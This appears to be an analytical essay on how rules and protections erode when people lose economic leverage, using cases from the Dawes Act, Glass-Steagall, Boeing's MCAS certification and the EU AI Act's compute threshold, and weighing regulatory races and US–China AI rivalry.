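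Under a dictatorship, people who did not work could not rely on votes to protect them. Nazi propaganda presented disabled patients as a waste of working people's money, and in 1940 and 1941 the regime gassed more than 70,000 of them. Hitler officially stopped the gassing after relatives and clergy protested, probably because he needed public support for the war. But doctors went on killing patients by other means.

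### How Native Americans lost land they legally owned

In 1887, Native American tribes held about 138 million acres, mostly as common property under treaties with the United States. By 1934 they had lost nearly two-thirds of that land, mostly through procedures that were legal at the time, and held about 48 million acres.

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. The government declared the remaining land "surplus" and sold about 60 million acres of it, mainly to white settlers. The government held each private plot in trust for 25 years, during which its owner could not sell it and nobody could tax it.

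That protection didn't last. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could override its treaties with tribes. A 1906 law let officials end the trust period early for any owner they judged "competent". The owner could then sell the land and had to pay tax on it. Many had little cash and lost their plots to tax collectors, lenders or swindlers. Native Americans lost about 27 million acres of individual plots before Congress ended the policy in 1934.

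Some of the law's supporters sincerely believed that private property would make Native Americans prosperous farmers. The law gave them the same kind of land titles other Americans had, but they had almost no say over the officials, courts and tax offices that decided what those titles were worth. Congress didn't make all of them citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after.

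In this case, owners did not see an attack on weaker people's property as a threat to their own. Settlers and banks kept buying, selling and lending against land across the American West while the government broke up the reservations next door. The government eventually agreed in 2009 to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its mismanagement of the trusts, but this was more than a century after it allotted the first plots, and most of the original owners were long dead.

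The comparison with AI is imperfect. The army had defeated the tribes and confined them to reservations before 1887, so they started from a far weaker position than today's citizens would. Racism also made it easier for other Americans to see the policy as no concern of theirs. The settlers didn't just have no need for the tribes' work; they also wanted their land. But AI owners might also want people's land, for power plants and data centres.

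### Britain's kings and landowners

Barnett's comparison of humanity's future with the history of the British aristocracy is more comforting, because the aristocrats lost their power but stayed rich. In the 1870s, about 7,000 families owned around four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Their members filled the House of Lords and most cabinets. Then cheap grain arrived from North America, and the price of British wheat more than halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, which lowered rents. From 1894, a new tax took up to 8% of large estates at death, and by 1949 the top rate was 80%. The Lords lost their veto over most laws in 1911, and in 1999 Parliament expelled all but 92 of the members who had inherited their seats.

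Many families sold land, but others put their money into company shares or held on to property in growing cities. The Grosvenors still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive districts. The royal family also kept its palaces and a public income, although no monarch has vetoed a law since 1708.

People disagree about whether force or gradual change took power from the kings, and the same question applies to the House of Lords. The Lords accepted wider voting rights in 1832 after riots, and only once the king had agreed to appoint enough new members to outvote them. They gave up their veto in 1911 under the same threat, by 131 votes to 114. But they did not face an army in 1911. By then their rents had fallen, industry had created rival fortunes, and two centuries of popular writers, most of them commoners, had made inherited power harder to defend, even to some of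 the people who had it.

Both explanations seem partly right. Earlier violence against kings made later threats believable, while economic change determined who was strong enough to make them. The Lords knew what was happening and argued about it for months, but that didn't save them, because the government could appoint new lords and the country could buy its wheat elsewhere.

British aristocrats were also luckier than some of their counterparts elsewhere. Russia's new government abolished landowners' rights to their estates without compensation in 1917, and many landowners fled or died. The British aristocracy had generations to adapt, and its successors wanted to marry into it and buy country houses of their own. Most people today have no estate to fall back on if their work loses its value.

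### The people in between

These cases contradict the claim that institutions serve people only while their work is needed, since pensioners and Gulf citizens live well without being needed. Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since the plantations of the American South depended completely on enslaved people.

People whose work the powerful did not need usually kept what they had if a group the powerful did need had a reason to support them. Pensioners can vote and have adult children who work. The industrialists who replaced the British aristocracy shared its interest in secure property. Native Americans had few such allies, and the voters who lived nearest to them wanted their land. This pattern comes from a handful of very different cases, so it deserves only moderate confidence. Only the oil studies have a large sample, and they measure democracy rather than how well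 people live.

In every case, most human work kept its value. Rulers who didn't need one group still needed others to farm, fight and run the offices, and these others could protect the first group or help rob it. If AI made nearly all human work worthless at once, the pensioner's working daughter would have no more bargaining power than the pensioner. No country has been in that situation. A slower change, in which translators lose their value years before electricians and soldiers do, would be much closer to these cases, because the first people to lose out would still have neighbours whose work the state needed.

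## How do rules lose force without being repealed?

Legislators passed laws that took away the House of Lords' veto and much of Native American tribes' land. People who dislike a rule often can't get a law passed to repeal it, but they may not need to. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, which builds on Thelen's earlier work with Wolfgang Streeck, describes four ways rules change. In three of them, the old rule stays on the books.

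### Drift, layering, conversion and displacement

Suppose a town's food code requires inspectors to visit every restaurant with more than 20 seats. Over ten years, half of these restaurants become delivery-only kitchens with no seats. The unchanged code no longer requires inspectors to visit them. This is called drift, in which changes in the world alter or eliminate a rule's effect while its text stays the same.

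Drift can suit politicians who would never dare to attack a rule in public. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power partly by leaving electoral districts unchanged while people moved to the cities, so that each rural vote counted for more. In the United States, the federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so it lost about a third of its value without any vote to cut it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, found that most American social programmes survived attempts to cut them but protected people less and less as work and families changed.

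Layering adds new rules or exceptions beside an old rule until they matter more than it does. The town might create a food truck licence that requires no inspections, and cooks would then start moving into trucks. Mahoney and Thelen's example is European pensions. Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private ones, which conservatives hope will slowly draw support away from the public system.

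In conversion, officials or firms reinterpret an existing rule or agency to serve a different purpose. For example, the health department might decide that a video filmed by the owner counts as an inspector's visit. In the early 1980s, France passed labour laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used unclear passages in them to set up their own forms of worker representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them further.

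Displacement replaces the old rule with a new one, as when the town scraps the code in favour of a voluntary hygiene certificate. It can happen overnight, or slowly as people move from one system to another.

Mahoney and Thelen adapt a scheme of Hacker's to predict which of these will happen. It depends on how easily a rule's defenders can block change, and on how much freedom officials have in reading and enforcing the rule:

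| | Officials have little freedom | Officials have much freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders can't easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

Farrell (2005), discussing Hacker's work in *Layering and Drift*, notes that American politics offers many chances to block a law, which makes it very hard to abolish a large programme. The same chances make it hard to update one. A senator who could stop a bill to abolish the minimum wage can just as easily stop a bill to raise it. So when conditions change, a rule's supporters need a new majority to preserve its effect, while its opponents can wait for it to lose force.

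The speed at which AI changes is probably the strongest reason to expect AI law to drift out of date. Rules for a slowly changing technology may need updating once in a generation, but AI rules may need it every year or two, and opponents get another chance to block each update.

None of the four mechanisms necessarily weakens a rule. In 1964 the US Congress created a deliberately weak commission against workplace discrimination. Its officials joined civil rights groups in bringing cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest of its kind in the world. Drift can also provoke resistance. Galvin and Hacker studied drift in American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that the disruption it causes creates new interests and alliances that respond to it, sometimes with large reforms.

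### How the wall between banks wore away

The American separation of commercial from investment banking went through all four changes. Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks deal in securities such as shares and bonds, and underwrite new ones by buying them from the issuer to resell to investors. After the crash of 1929 and thousands of bank failures, Congress separated the two businesses in four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, known together as the Glass-Steagall Act. The bank J.P. Morgan had to split, and some of its partners left to found the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

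The Glass-Steagall Act first lost force through drift, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*. The law kept banks out of most securities business, but it didn't stop securities firms from competing with banks for savers and borrowers. When inflation pushed market interest rates far above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors, savers moved their money into funds run by securities firms. Large companies began to sell short-term debt to investors instead of borrowing from banks. Much of the banks' former business had moved to the securities industry, even though the law still separated the two.

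Congress also added layers by passing several laws that lengthened the list of securities banks could handle but left the general ban in place.

The most important step was a conversion of section 20 of the act, which barred banks from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing in securities. In 1987, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, ruled that a bank's sister company was not "engaged principally" in this business if it earned only a small part of its revenue from securities that the bank itself could not handle. The Fed set the limit at 5% of revenue, then raised it to 10% in 1989 and to 25% from March 1997, all without any change to the wording of section 20.

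The limit loosened proportionally more than these percentages rose, because business in government bonds, which banks could handle anyway, didn't count towards it. A company that earned $90 million a year from government bonds could earn another $4.7 million from restricted securities under the 5% limit, $10 million under the 10% limit, and $30 million under the 25% limit. The last increase therefore tripled the restricted business such a company could do.

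The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) records the public response to that increase. Of the 42 comments, 26 came from banks and their trade groups, and 34 were in favour. The securities firms' association warned that a 25% limit could make section 20 meaningless, because banks could join with the largest investment banks in the country. It also feared that banks would lose interest in a proper reform by Congress once they had most of what they wanted.

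The first warning was accurate. Two years later, the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Federal Reserve Approves Merger of Travelers and Citicorp* (1998) reported a widespread belief that few if any major investment banks earned more than 25% of their revenue from restricted business. The Fed had also imposed 28 "firewalls", rules that limited dealings between banks and their securities subsidiaries, according to FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping*, and it loosened those as well. The Federal Reserve's *About Securities Underwriting and Dealing Subsidiaries* eventually listed eight operating standards.

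In April 1998, Citicorp, which owned one of America's largest banks, agreed to merge with Travelers, a group that sold insurance and owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The new company, Citigroup, would have assets of $751 billion, according to Deseret News' *Fed Clears the Merger of Citicorp, Travelers*. The main legal obstacle was the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which barred the owners of banks from most insurance business. People often remember the merger as a breach of Glass-Steagall, but that law was a minor obstacle by then because Salomon Smith Barney already met the 25% limit.

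That law gave any company that bought a bank two years to dispose of businesses it was not allowed to keep, and let the Fed extend this by up to three years, evidently to allow an orderly sale. Simpson Thacher thought it clear that Travelers and the Fed both expected to use the full five years unless Congress changed the law first. The Fed could have demanded a plan for selling the insurance companies, but it accepted a general promise to comply. This was a second conversion, because a period meant for selling forbidden businesses was used to wait for them to become legal. In 1985 the Fed had refused to let Citibank insure property abroad because the business was "inherently risky", but it didn't discuss that danger in its 1998 order.

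Congress did change the law in November 1999, when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed two of Glass-Steagall's four sections and let one company own banks, securities firms and insurers. This was only partial displacement, because a deposit-taking bank still can't underwrite most securities itself. By October 2000, the businesses Citigroup still wasn't allowed to keep made up less than 2% of its assets, and the Fed gave it another year to deal with them, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Granted Extension to Complete Divestitures* (2000).

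It's hard to know how much the merger contributed to the repeal. Banks had wanted reform for years, and a version of the bill passed the House of Representatives by a single vote in May 1998. But the country's largest financial company now stood to lose its insurance business if Congress did nothing, which must have strengthened the lobbying for the bill.

The case doesn't fit Mahoney and Thelen's table very well. Opponents blocked repeal in Congress for years, which should have led to layering or drift, but the decisive change was conversion. This seems to have happened because opponents could stop a bill but not the Fed. Securities firms sued and mostly lost, because courts accepted any reasonable reading of the law by the agency in charge of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in this way, so American agencies will now find conversion harder, whether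 they want to loosen a rule or extend it to something new.

### When does influence amount to capture?

The banks asked for each of these changes and got most of them, which raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic argument for expecting this. Suppose a rule change would bring ten companies $40 million a year each and cost 100 million households $5 each. The public would lose $500 million, more than the $400 million the companies would gain. But each company has a reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while no household will give up an evening to save $5, so politicians and officials will hear almost entirely from the companies.

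Stigler expected industries to try to weaken regulation, but also to seek it out, for example to keep competitors away. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set weight limits for trucks roughly in line with the interests of farmers, who wanted to use heavy trucks, and railways, which wanted to keep them off the road.

This reasoning applies easily to AI, where a handful of companies can gain or lose billions from a single rule. But an outcome that an industry likes isn't necessarily capture, because industries sometimes ask for changes that are also good for the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore argue that anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough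 to have plausibly caused it.

By that standard, the case against the Fed is incomplete. The banks worked for a higher limit, but securities firms, also rich and well organised, opposed it. It also isn't clear that the public interest required keeping banking separate from the securities business. The Fed cited several studies of the years before 1933, which found that securities sold by banks' affiliates had done at least as well as those sold by independent firms.

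A rule can also lose force without any lobbying if its enforcement weakens. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a violation and the fine is $1 million, which deters any violation worth less than $200,000. If the industry doubles in size but the number of inspectors stays the same, the chance of detection falls to 10%. If prices also double, the real value of the fine halves. The rule now deters only violations worth less than $50,000 at the original prices, a quarter of the earlier threshold. Mahoney and Thelen count this kind of neglect as drift. They note that American workplace safety has varied greatly between presidents under the same law, depending on how vigorously the safety agency enforced it.

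### What the aviation regulator no longer knew

A regulator can lose knowledge as well as inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, has always relied on manufacturers' employees for some of the checking. One reason is money. In 2019 the head of the agency told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Another reason is that nobody knows a new aircraft better than the engineers who designed it.

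The FAA's control over the engineers who checked designs on its behalf loosened over time. The agency used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company itself chose and managed them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The agency at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the new aircraft, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

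The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know Boeing had made it more powerful, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

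The duty to prove that an aircraft is safe was still in force, but the FAA had handed so much of the work to the manufacturer that its own staff could no longer tell which parts of the design needed a closer look. This weakness is hard to see from inside the agency, because an official who doesn't know that a system has changed has no reason to ask about it. Engineers who want to do technical work will also prefer the company where that work is done, so the agency will have to delegate even more.

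Just over three weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, Congress reversed course and gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. Voters and legislators noticed the damage and repaired the rule, as optimists about institutions would expect, but only after two crashes. AI regulators begin further behind, because the FAA once had the expertise it lost, while most people who understand frontier models have always worked for the companies that build them.

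### A threshold that shrinks by itself

The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold whose effect is likely to drift over time. The law puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole European market or society. These developers must test the models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

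Training compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. If better algorithms divide the computing needed for a given ability by g each year, a model that first took C operations can be matched after t years with

C / g^t.

At the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3). An ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^24 in a year, 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and 3.7 × 10^23 in three, one twenty-seventh of the original amount. A developer could then build a model as capable as one that is at the 10^25 threshold today while staying far below that threshold.

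The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That corresponds to a g of about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3:

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Operations needed after three years for an ability that takes 10^25 today | Years until an ability that takes 10^26 today needs only 10^25 |
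|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
| 5.3 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.4 |

Even at the slowest rate, a model that uses just enough computing to trigger the rule could, within four years, be as capable as one that uses ten times as much today.

Companies at the frontier won't escape the rule this way, because they spend the savings on larger models. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, the raw computing they can buy grows by a factor of 3.75 each year (1.5 × 2.5), so a frontier model of 10^26 operations would be followed three years later by one of about 5 × 10^27. The developers that do escape are smaller ones that reach the same abilities a few years later. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the risk comes from a model being the most capable in the world or from it having a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the second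 case, a developer with a small budget and few safety staff may be the more worrying one.

The law provides for this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It must take account of better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can also place a single model in the group because of its abilities or number of users, even if the model is below the figure. The law is therefore much better protected against drift than the American minimum wage.

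But the Commission has to use these powers. If g is 3, it would have to cut the figure by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same abilities, and each cut would bring in new companies with a reason to object. In a little over four years, the figure would fall to about 10^23 operations, the level that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as the sign that a model is general-purpose. Nearly every general-purpose model would then count as a systemic risk. Before then, the Commission would need a better measure than computing, such as tests of what a model can do.

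### Erosion or sensible correction?

Some rules deserve to weaken because they rest on a mistake or have outlived the danger they were written for. But people who want to loosen a rule nearly always call it outdated, so their description doesn't help much in judging whether it should weaken.

The most useful evidence is about the harm that a rule guards against. If that harm was never real, or has become rare for reasons unrelated to the rule, loosening the rule is a correction. The studies that the Fed cited are evidence of this kind for Glass-Steagall. The evidence from later events is less clear. Some people blame the repeal for the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and Citigroup did need a large government rescue. But Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the firms whose collapse did most to spread the panic, were investment banks of a kind that Glass-Steagall had always allowed. Comparisons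 over time don't settle the question either, because the 1933 act also created deposit insurance, which gave savers a more direct reason not to panic. The Congressional Research Service calls the historical and international comparisons inconclusive.

When a rule is no longer enforced, it also matters whether something else now prevents the same harm. A town can safely stop inspecting kitchens for gas leaks if every stove shuts off its gas when it leaks, but not if the town has run out of inspectors. When the FAA delegated more of its checks to Boeing, the checks formally continued, but nobody independent of Boeing did enough of them to catch the change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

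How a change happens is weaker evidence. Congress repealed parts of Glass-Steagall openly, by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate, after decades of argument, but the Fed had already removed most of section 20's effect through technical rulings that few voters can have heard of. A regulator honestly looking for the right level should also sometimes tighten a rule. The Fed raised the revenue limit both times it changed it, but this proves little because it had deliberately started low to gain experience. On balance, the end of Glass-Steagall looks like a defensible correction that officials largely made before Congress agreed to it, while the delegation to Boeing looks like erosion.

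The same evidence would help to judge the AI threshold. Suppose that in 2029 models with today's abilities drop out of the rule. That would be a correction if the Commission let it happen because independent tests had found that these models add little to what a criminal can already do with free software. If they dropped out because nobody at the Commission had the time or political support to review the figure, it would be drift, even if no one had yet been harmed.

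## Do countries and states weaken their rules to attract or keep an industry?

Governments may deliberately loosen their rules because they fear that an industry will leave for a place with looser ones. The legal scholars Daniels and Alarie list jobs, investment and tax revenue as the losses a government expects when companies leave. If every government gives in to this fear, all of them may end up with weaker rules than any of them wants, an outcome called a race to the bottom.

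### How undercutting works

Suppose East and West are neighbouring states with five factories each. A factory brings its state 3 in wages and taxes. Under lax rules it also does 1 of damage there, so it is worth only 2. If one state is laxer than the other, all ten factories move to it. In each cell, East's total comes first:

| | West is strict | West is lax |
|---|---|---|
| East is strict | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
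| East is lax | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

East does better with lax rules whatever West does, and the same is true of West. Both therefore end up with 10, although each would have 15 if both had stayed strict.

This changes if factories can't easily move. If only two of West's five would leave, East would get 14 by going lax (seven factories worth 2 each), so it would rather keep its strict rules and its 15. In general, undercutting a strict neighbour pays only if

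share of the neighbour's factories that would move > damage per factory ÷ (benefit per factory − damage per factory).

Here, more than half would have to move. But the formula includes only the damage within the state's own borders. If half of the smoke blows across the border, the threshold drops from half to a fifth. AI is an extreme case, because criminals anywhere can misuse a model built in one country, and the developer's home country suffers only part of the harm.

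A large market can also stop the race to weaken rules if its own rules cover everything sold there. A carmaker that moves its factory to a state with lax rules still has to meet the exhaust limits of every place it sells cars. And strict rules can attract business when buyers value them. For example, hospitals may trust a medicine because a demanding regulator approved it.

### Charters, taxes and smokestacks

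In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a regulatory race requires companies to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules with those moves in mind. They found that both happen only rarely. More often, local rules differ because local politics differs, and rules usually converge because governments agreed on common ones or copied each other. An earlier review by Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) describes research showing that globalisation often accompanies more regulation.

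Company charters come closest to meeting both conditions. An American company can choose which state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders, and it can change states without moving its offices. New Jersey was the most popular choice until 1913, when it tightened its law and companies began to prefer Delaware. Delaware has only about a million people, but it is now the legal home of around two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies. Taxes and fees from all the businesses registered there, most of them far smaller, provide a quarter or more of the state's budget.

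In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had headed the federal agency that regulates securities, accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom" that favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, also a law professor, replied that investors pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so managers who need money have a reason to choose a state with good law. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article, argues instead that states converge on mainstream rules because companies want familiar ones and because unusual rules might provoke Congress to step in.

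Recent events seem to fit Cary's account better. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas. In March 2025, amid worries that other companies would follow, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling owner. Even if Winter is right, share prices protect only investors, and people harmed by a company's products have no say in where it incorporates.

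Corporate taxes, which Carruthers and Lamoreaux did not review, are the clearest case of a race to the bottom. The average rate across countries fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% today. Small countries have the most to gain from cutting their rates. Suppose companies earn 100 in a large country and 10 in a small one, and both countries tax profits at 30%. If halving the rate attracts another 50 in profits, a cut would lower the large country's revenue from 30 to 22.5 but triple the small country's from 3 to 9.

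Even competition to cut company tax rates has had limits. Britain cut its rate from 52% to 19% but raised it to 25% in 2023. In rich countries, company taxes still bring in about the same share of national income as in 1980, partly because profits have grown and governments have closed loopholes.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. If a tax haven charges 5%, another country can collect the missing 10 points, so the haven loses revenue without becoming more attractive to companies. Ireland, whose rate was 12.5%, now charges large groups 15%. But the United States turned against the agreement and threatened retaliation, and in January 2026 the participating countries exempted American groups from the main cross-border rules. An agreement can keep countries from undercutting each other's taxes, but a country powerful enough to punish the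 others may still get an exemption.

Pollution rules are a closer parallel to AI regulation, because both concern harm to outsiders. American states enforce many federal environmental laws and can vary how vigorously they do it. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) studied enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. It found that states responded to what their economic competitors did, but Konisky's related work found that some states weakened enforcement under competition while others strengthened it. In another study, Konisky found modest evidence that states with smaller economies react more to their rivals, as the tax example would suggest.

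Newer studies are less reassuring. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* (Woods, 2021) found that competition between states helped spread state laws that forbid agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Konisky and Woods then examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. This time they found the pattern the theory predicts, in which states weaken enforcement in response to more lenient rivals but don't strengthen it in response to stricter ones.

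The new result deserves more weight because it covers more than twice as many years, although some of the rules it covers are different. It describes how states react to each other and doesn't imply that regulation collapsed. Air pollution from American factories fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew, under federal standards that no state could formally weaken. States seem to have competed over enforcement, which few voters follow. Swire, a law professor, argued that competition between states would cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

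### When the strictest market sets the rule

Competition can also spread strict rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995. Federal law had long let California set tougher exhaust limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers built cars that met them because the state's market was too big to abandon. Other states then adopted California's limits. The effect depended on California's legal powers as well as its size, and in 2025 Congress revoked federal permission for several of the state's newest vehicle rules.

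The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar effect for the European Union, called the Brussels effect. Companies want access to its roughly 450 million consumers, who, unlike factories, won't move to a country with weaker rules. Companies often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to run two versions of their business. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* lists the fields where she documents this, including competition policy, environmental standards and data protection.

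A developer facing a European rule can stay in Europe by following the rule worldwide or by building a separate European version of its model, or it can leave. Suppose it would earn $4 billion a year in Europe after paying to comply there. If a separate version would cost $2 billion a year and following the rule worldwide would lose it $1 billion of business elsewhere, it will sell one version everywhere. If following the rule worldwide would lose it $3 billion, it will build two versions. If each way of staying would cost more than $4 billion, it will leave Europe.

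Running different AI models in different regions can take too much computing power, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*. The law firm says Anthropic has already made a change worldwide to comply with the Act, apparently adding a hidden statistical mark to the text its models write. But the firm also expects some developers to delay or withhold features in Europe. The larger American developers have mostly chosen to comply. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic among those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers can also choose to write their EU safety reports so that other regulators would accept them too, as Christoph (2026) points out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*.

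*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found much less evidence of the AI Act than of the EU's data protection law in developers' privacy policies. The policies still use the data protection law's terms, but only the French developer Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is a weak test of the Act's influence, because the Act mostly covers matters other than privacy and the EU could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models when the study appeared.

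Governments have copied the AI Act less than companies have followed it. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung judged that governments were likely to copy it and companies likely to follow it, according to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that imitation by governments was plausible because a company that already follows the strictest rules will lobby other governments to adopt them, so that its competitors have to pay for compliance too. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found laws modelled on the Act only in Peru, and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. South Korea has since brought into force an AI law that borrows some European ideas.

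The Brussels effect seems to influence AI products, but only partly. It affects models much less if a developer uses them only for its own research and never sells them in Europe, and these may be its most capable models.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Rivalry between the United States and China can weaken rules even if no company ever moves, because the two countries are competing for a military and economic lead. Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that races are rare is therefore weak evidence about this one.

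Supporters of light regulation argue that AI will transform intelligence work, cyberattacks and weapons, so a country that falls behind may be unable to defend itself. American rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones. A treaty might slow both, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens. Some supporters add that the first country to build very powerful AI will shape the values it serves, so that country should be a democracy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfectly aligned AI.

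Self-improving AI strengthens this case, because the same lead in months becomes a larger lead in ability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer six months ahead has about 3.2 times as much of it as its rival (the square root of 10). If using AI to do AI research raised that growth to a hundredfold a year, the same six-month lead would mean 10 times as much. A rule that delayed the leader by two months would then cut its advantage from 10 times to about 4.6 times, unless the follower slowed down too.

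In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the three assumptions the argument depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty development removes.

Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular user ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Arbel and Tokson explain that a leader helps its followers by showing them what works. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed that models do much better if they reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap in 2026 at two to three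 months, while ChinaTalk later estimated six to seven.

A short lead doesn't clearly favour regulation, though. Losing two months matters more to a country that is three months ahead than to one that is two years ahead, unless nobody can do anything decisive in three months. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would make so short a lead decisive, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They may be right, but METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this less safe to assume.

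Abiri's second reply is partly convincing. China also regulates AI. It has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Baidu reportedly held back its chatbot for about six months because of them. But China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of those rules, so rivalry may have loosened its rules too. Abiri also notes that the median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge companies fees. That shows a well-funded regulator can work faster, but a ten-month review would still be very slow for AI. Several of his other examples come from finance and car manufacturing, and he concedes that badly designed rules can be very costly.

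His third reply is the strongest. A developer that races ahead without guarding its models may have them stolen, so rules that require protection against theft help preserve the lead as well as public safety. Deregulation can also make it easier for criminals to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and harder for anyone to keep control of very capable AI. Arbel and Tokson add that a country may attack first if it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, and that treating AI as a race can make both sides afraid enough to start one.

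But American rules can't prevent harm from a Chinese open model, so they remove only part of these dangers. The rivalry argument therefore has some force against rules that take months to satisfy and bind only one side. It has very little force against rules that impose little burden, such as reporting serious incidents or securing models against theft. Often, people who use the argument don't make this distinction. In 2025, OpenAI and Google both warned the US government about global competition in submissions that also objected to state AI laws, and both have an obvious interest in having fewer rules to follow. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) questions whether the two countries want the same thing, since China puts more emphasis on efficiency, robots and self-sufficiency in chips.

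### Would frontier developers leave?

AI developers have suggested that they might relocate. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the EU's code. In 2025, Abiri reports, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but it was asking for more electricity for data centres, not weaker safety rules. In a survey by Tech Nation, a group that supports British startups, 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of Britain. But most people who consider moving don't move, and a startup with twenty employees can leave far more easily than OpenAI can.

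A developer that left Europe would still be subject to the EU's AI Act unless it also gave up its European customers. Partly to prevent evasion, the Act covers foreign companies when they intend their systems' output to be used in the EU, according to a passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

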